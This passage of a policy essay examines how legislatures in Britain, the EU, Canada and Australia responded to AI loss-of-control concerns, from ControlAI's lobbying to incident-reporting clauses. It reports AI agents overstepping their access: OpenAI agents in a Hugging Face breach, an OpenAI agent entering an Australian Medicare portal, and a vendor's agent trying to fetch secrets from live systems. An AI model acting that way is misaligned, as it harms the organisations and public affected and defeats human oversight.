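Members who accept a half-hour meeting about the dangers of superintelligence are probably more worried or curious about AI than those who ignore the invitation. If 1,000 members were invited, 150 accepted and 75 signed, the signing rate would be 50% among those who accepted but 7.5% among those invited. Some of the 75 may have already agreed with the statement before the meeting. To find out how many changed their minds, ControlAI would need to know what they thought beforehand and what similar members who had no meeting thought afterwards. Schiff and Schiff could make such a comparison in their American email experiment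 because they randomly assigned the message each office received.

It also seems from the evaluation's figures that many signatures didn't depend on a briefing. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings each produced a signature, meetings would account for about 78. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to messages from constituents. García Martínez says existing supporters introduced their colleagues, so some members may have signed because they trusted a colleague.

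The statement's wording also limits what the signatures show. Its first sentence accurately reports what other people have said, so a member can sign it without expecting extinction. In the last sentence, signatories ask the government to do what Labour had promised, so a Labour MP could sign and remain loyal. The statement doesn't mention a ban, although García Martínez says ControlAI's later conversations turned to one. The campaign therefore shows that, contrary to many predictions, the word "extinction" doesn't put off every politician, but it shows much less about how many would vote for a strict law.

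Signing a statement commits a member to less than backing a bill does. Eleven MPs supported new clause 12, compared with roughly 46 who had signed the statement by May, and no one had to vote on the clause. Still, the campaign did more than draw attention. ControlAI helped write an amendment and found MPs to table it, which is comparable to getting a bill introduced in an American legislature.

The British system also makes it hard for backbenchers to turn support into law, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counts 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and such meetings don't prove undue influence. But a campaign that persuades a tenth of Parliament may achieve little if it doesn't reach ministers. Friends of the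 Earth reached them with its campaign for a climate law, which gathered 412 MPs' signatures. A government bill appeared 18 months after the campaign began.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the shutdown idea in the Lords with an amendment to the same cyber security bill. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that Britain would also need to depend less on foreign technology. The government rejected the idea of a shutdown power on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

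This argument is right about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents did not need British data centres, so no order from London would have stopped them. But it is a weaker argument against having any shutdown power at all. A minister might want to disconnect an AI system inside a British hospital network or power company, and it wouldn't matter if the same model was still running in California. The government didn't explain why it shouldn't have the power to do that.

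Sobel also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September, which ControlAI drafted. It would prohibit superintelligence, monitor and restrict its "precursors", and promote an international ban. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence mainly by comparison with human ability, but Sobel's bill defines it by what it could do to the state. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it means an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition would exclude a highly intelligent system that posed no threat to the authorities, but might include a much less capable one that was very good at hacking. Developers would have to determine whether the definition covered a system before they finished building it.

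The bill is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government, and few of these become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, and says it is unlikely to go much further without government support. The article also reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new AI bill.

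The UK government went further on gathering information about AI systems than on shutting them down. In an October speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She feared that even incident reporting might be required only of the "victims", such as a hospital or water company, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

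On 19 October the UK government tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. By late November the bill was back in the Commons with a clause that would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the Hugging Face breach is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill.

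This is better evidence that an incident changed legislation than anything in Congress. The clause is about software agents and cyber incidents, so it is much closer to the breach than to the warnings of extinction that filled the news in September. The government had also shown little interest before. An amendment before MPs in June would have given officials 72 hours to send technical information about incidents involving machine learning to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. MPs didn't vote on it. So the idea of collecting such information existed before the breach, and the government took up something similar afterwards, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

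Other causes are possible. Andy Burnham had become prime minister over the summer and given Narayan a seat in cabinet. Peers were also pressing the government with their own amendments. One, from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, was meant to test whether the bill's rules for digital services already covered AI agents. Miller works for HelmGuard, a security vendor, and has a commercial reason to stress the danger from agents.

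The clause is also modest, since it applies only after an incident, and reporting a near miss is voluntary. Miller objects that a business can't lose oversight it never had, and says that HelmGuard caught one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems. No incident followed, so the clause would not have applied. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the minister what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her with an example.

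Burnham sounded more alarmed than any earlier prime minister. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He said the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027. Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work.

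10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents these as principles for nations to agree on and doesn't mention a bill. Burnham could probably get one through Parliament, so Britain's shortage of law is harder to explain by opponents blocking it. He may think a national law would achieve little against companies based mostly in the United States, which was also the government's reason for rejecting a kill switch. He may also want to keep those companies cooperating, since the Institute relies on them for access to models before release.

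### The European Union's expert drafters

The risk of losing control of AI entered an official EU text without an incident to prompt it or a vote on the wording. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous.

For these models, the finished Act mentions the danger only in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. The House of Lords Library quotes the same phrase about control from the Bletchley declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the Act about five weeks later. The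 summit therefore seems to have influenced European law more clearly than British law.

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing systemic risk. Loss of control was on the list of risks in the first draft, in November 2024, and remained there in the final version, in July 2025.

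Public alarm had at most an indirect effect. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act responded to the pause letter by calling for a summit on very powerful AI, though they disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements". Their call helped put the most powerful models on the agenda. The specific wording came later, from people who had studied the risk for years. Their own alarm may well have mattered, since choosing Bengio as a chair made it likely that loss of control would be considered.

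Drafting by experts had two drawbacks. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, although the Act's own duties still apply to the company. The list of risks also became narrower. The first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside loss of control, but discrimination is not among the four risks that the final Code requires companies to always assess. This is a better example than any of the parliamentary debates of what critics mean when they say that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms, although the drafters may have thought that other laws dealt with discrimination.

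### Canada's hearings

ControlAI used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 legislators in about nine months. The group says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. According to Andrea, ControlAI's representatives testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher David Krueger.

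Several of these witnesses represent organisations that want to stop the development of superintelligence, so Canadian members heard the case for a ban far more directly than American senators did in 2023. However, ControlAI's list is incomplete and names the witnesses it is pleased about. Its claim to have caused the hearings is also hard to check. A committee already planning to study AI would have been more willing to meet campaigners, who could then have concluded that their meeting led to the hearings.

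Neither ControlAI's account nor lgonza's mentions a recommendation from the legislators themselves, as distinct from witnesses' calls for a ban. As of May 2026, the evaluation listed the hearings and a new campaign for a prohibition in Canada, but no bill. Any proposal would have needed a new bill, because the government's earlier Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

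### Australia's Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The disclosure came late, and a hearing followed in October. This is more awkward for a legislature than the break-in at Hugging Face, because nearly all Australians use Medicare and most have never heard of Hugging Face. A member of parliament can explain to any constituent why an AI company's software should not have access to Medicare.

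The delay also suggests a bill on reporting, since the obvious complaint is that nobody had to tell the government sooner that an agent had been in one of its systems. A hearing in October left little time to pass such a bill by 4 December, so the case can't yet show whether incidents that affect public services lead to law more often than those that affect private companies.

The breach had some influence abroad. IT Pro reports that Narayan warned in his October speech that a major cyber attack similar to Australia's recent healthcare breach, apparently the same breach, was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain. Describing the breach as a cyber attack fits the government's decision to address AI agents in a cyber security bill, which places duties mainly on organisations that might be attacked.

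### Triggers and results

Britain takes up four rows of the table because its proposals had different origins and met different fates.

| Case | Trigger | Frame | Legislative act | Legal result at 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Lords debate | MI5 head's warning, October 2025 | Future threat to national security | Debate on 8 January 2026 | None |
| UK: new clause 12 | ControlAI's campaign | Catastrophic emergency | Amendment tabled 18 March 2026 | Dropped in June without a vote |
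| UK: Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI's campaign and the summer's incidents | Threat to the authority of the state | Private member's bill, September 2026 | Not enacted; no government support |
| UK: clause on AI agents | Probably the Hugging Face breach | Cyber security | Government amendment tabled 19 October 2026 | In a bill before the Commons in late November |
| EU: Code of Practice | No incident; expert drafting under the AI Act | Systemic risk | Recital in the Act, 2024; definition in the Code, 2025 | Binding Act, voluntary Code |
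| Canada | ControlAI's outreach, by its own account | Extinction from superintelligence | Hearings | No known law |
| Australia | Access to a Medicare portal, June 2026 | Breach of a public service | Hearing in October 2026 | No known law |
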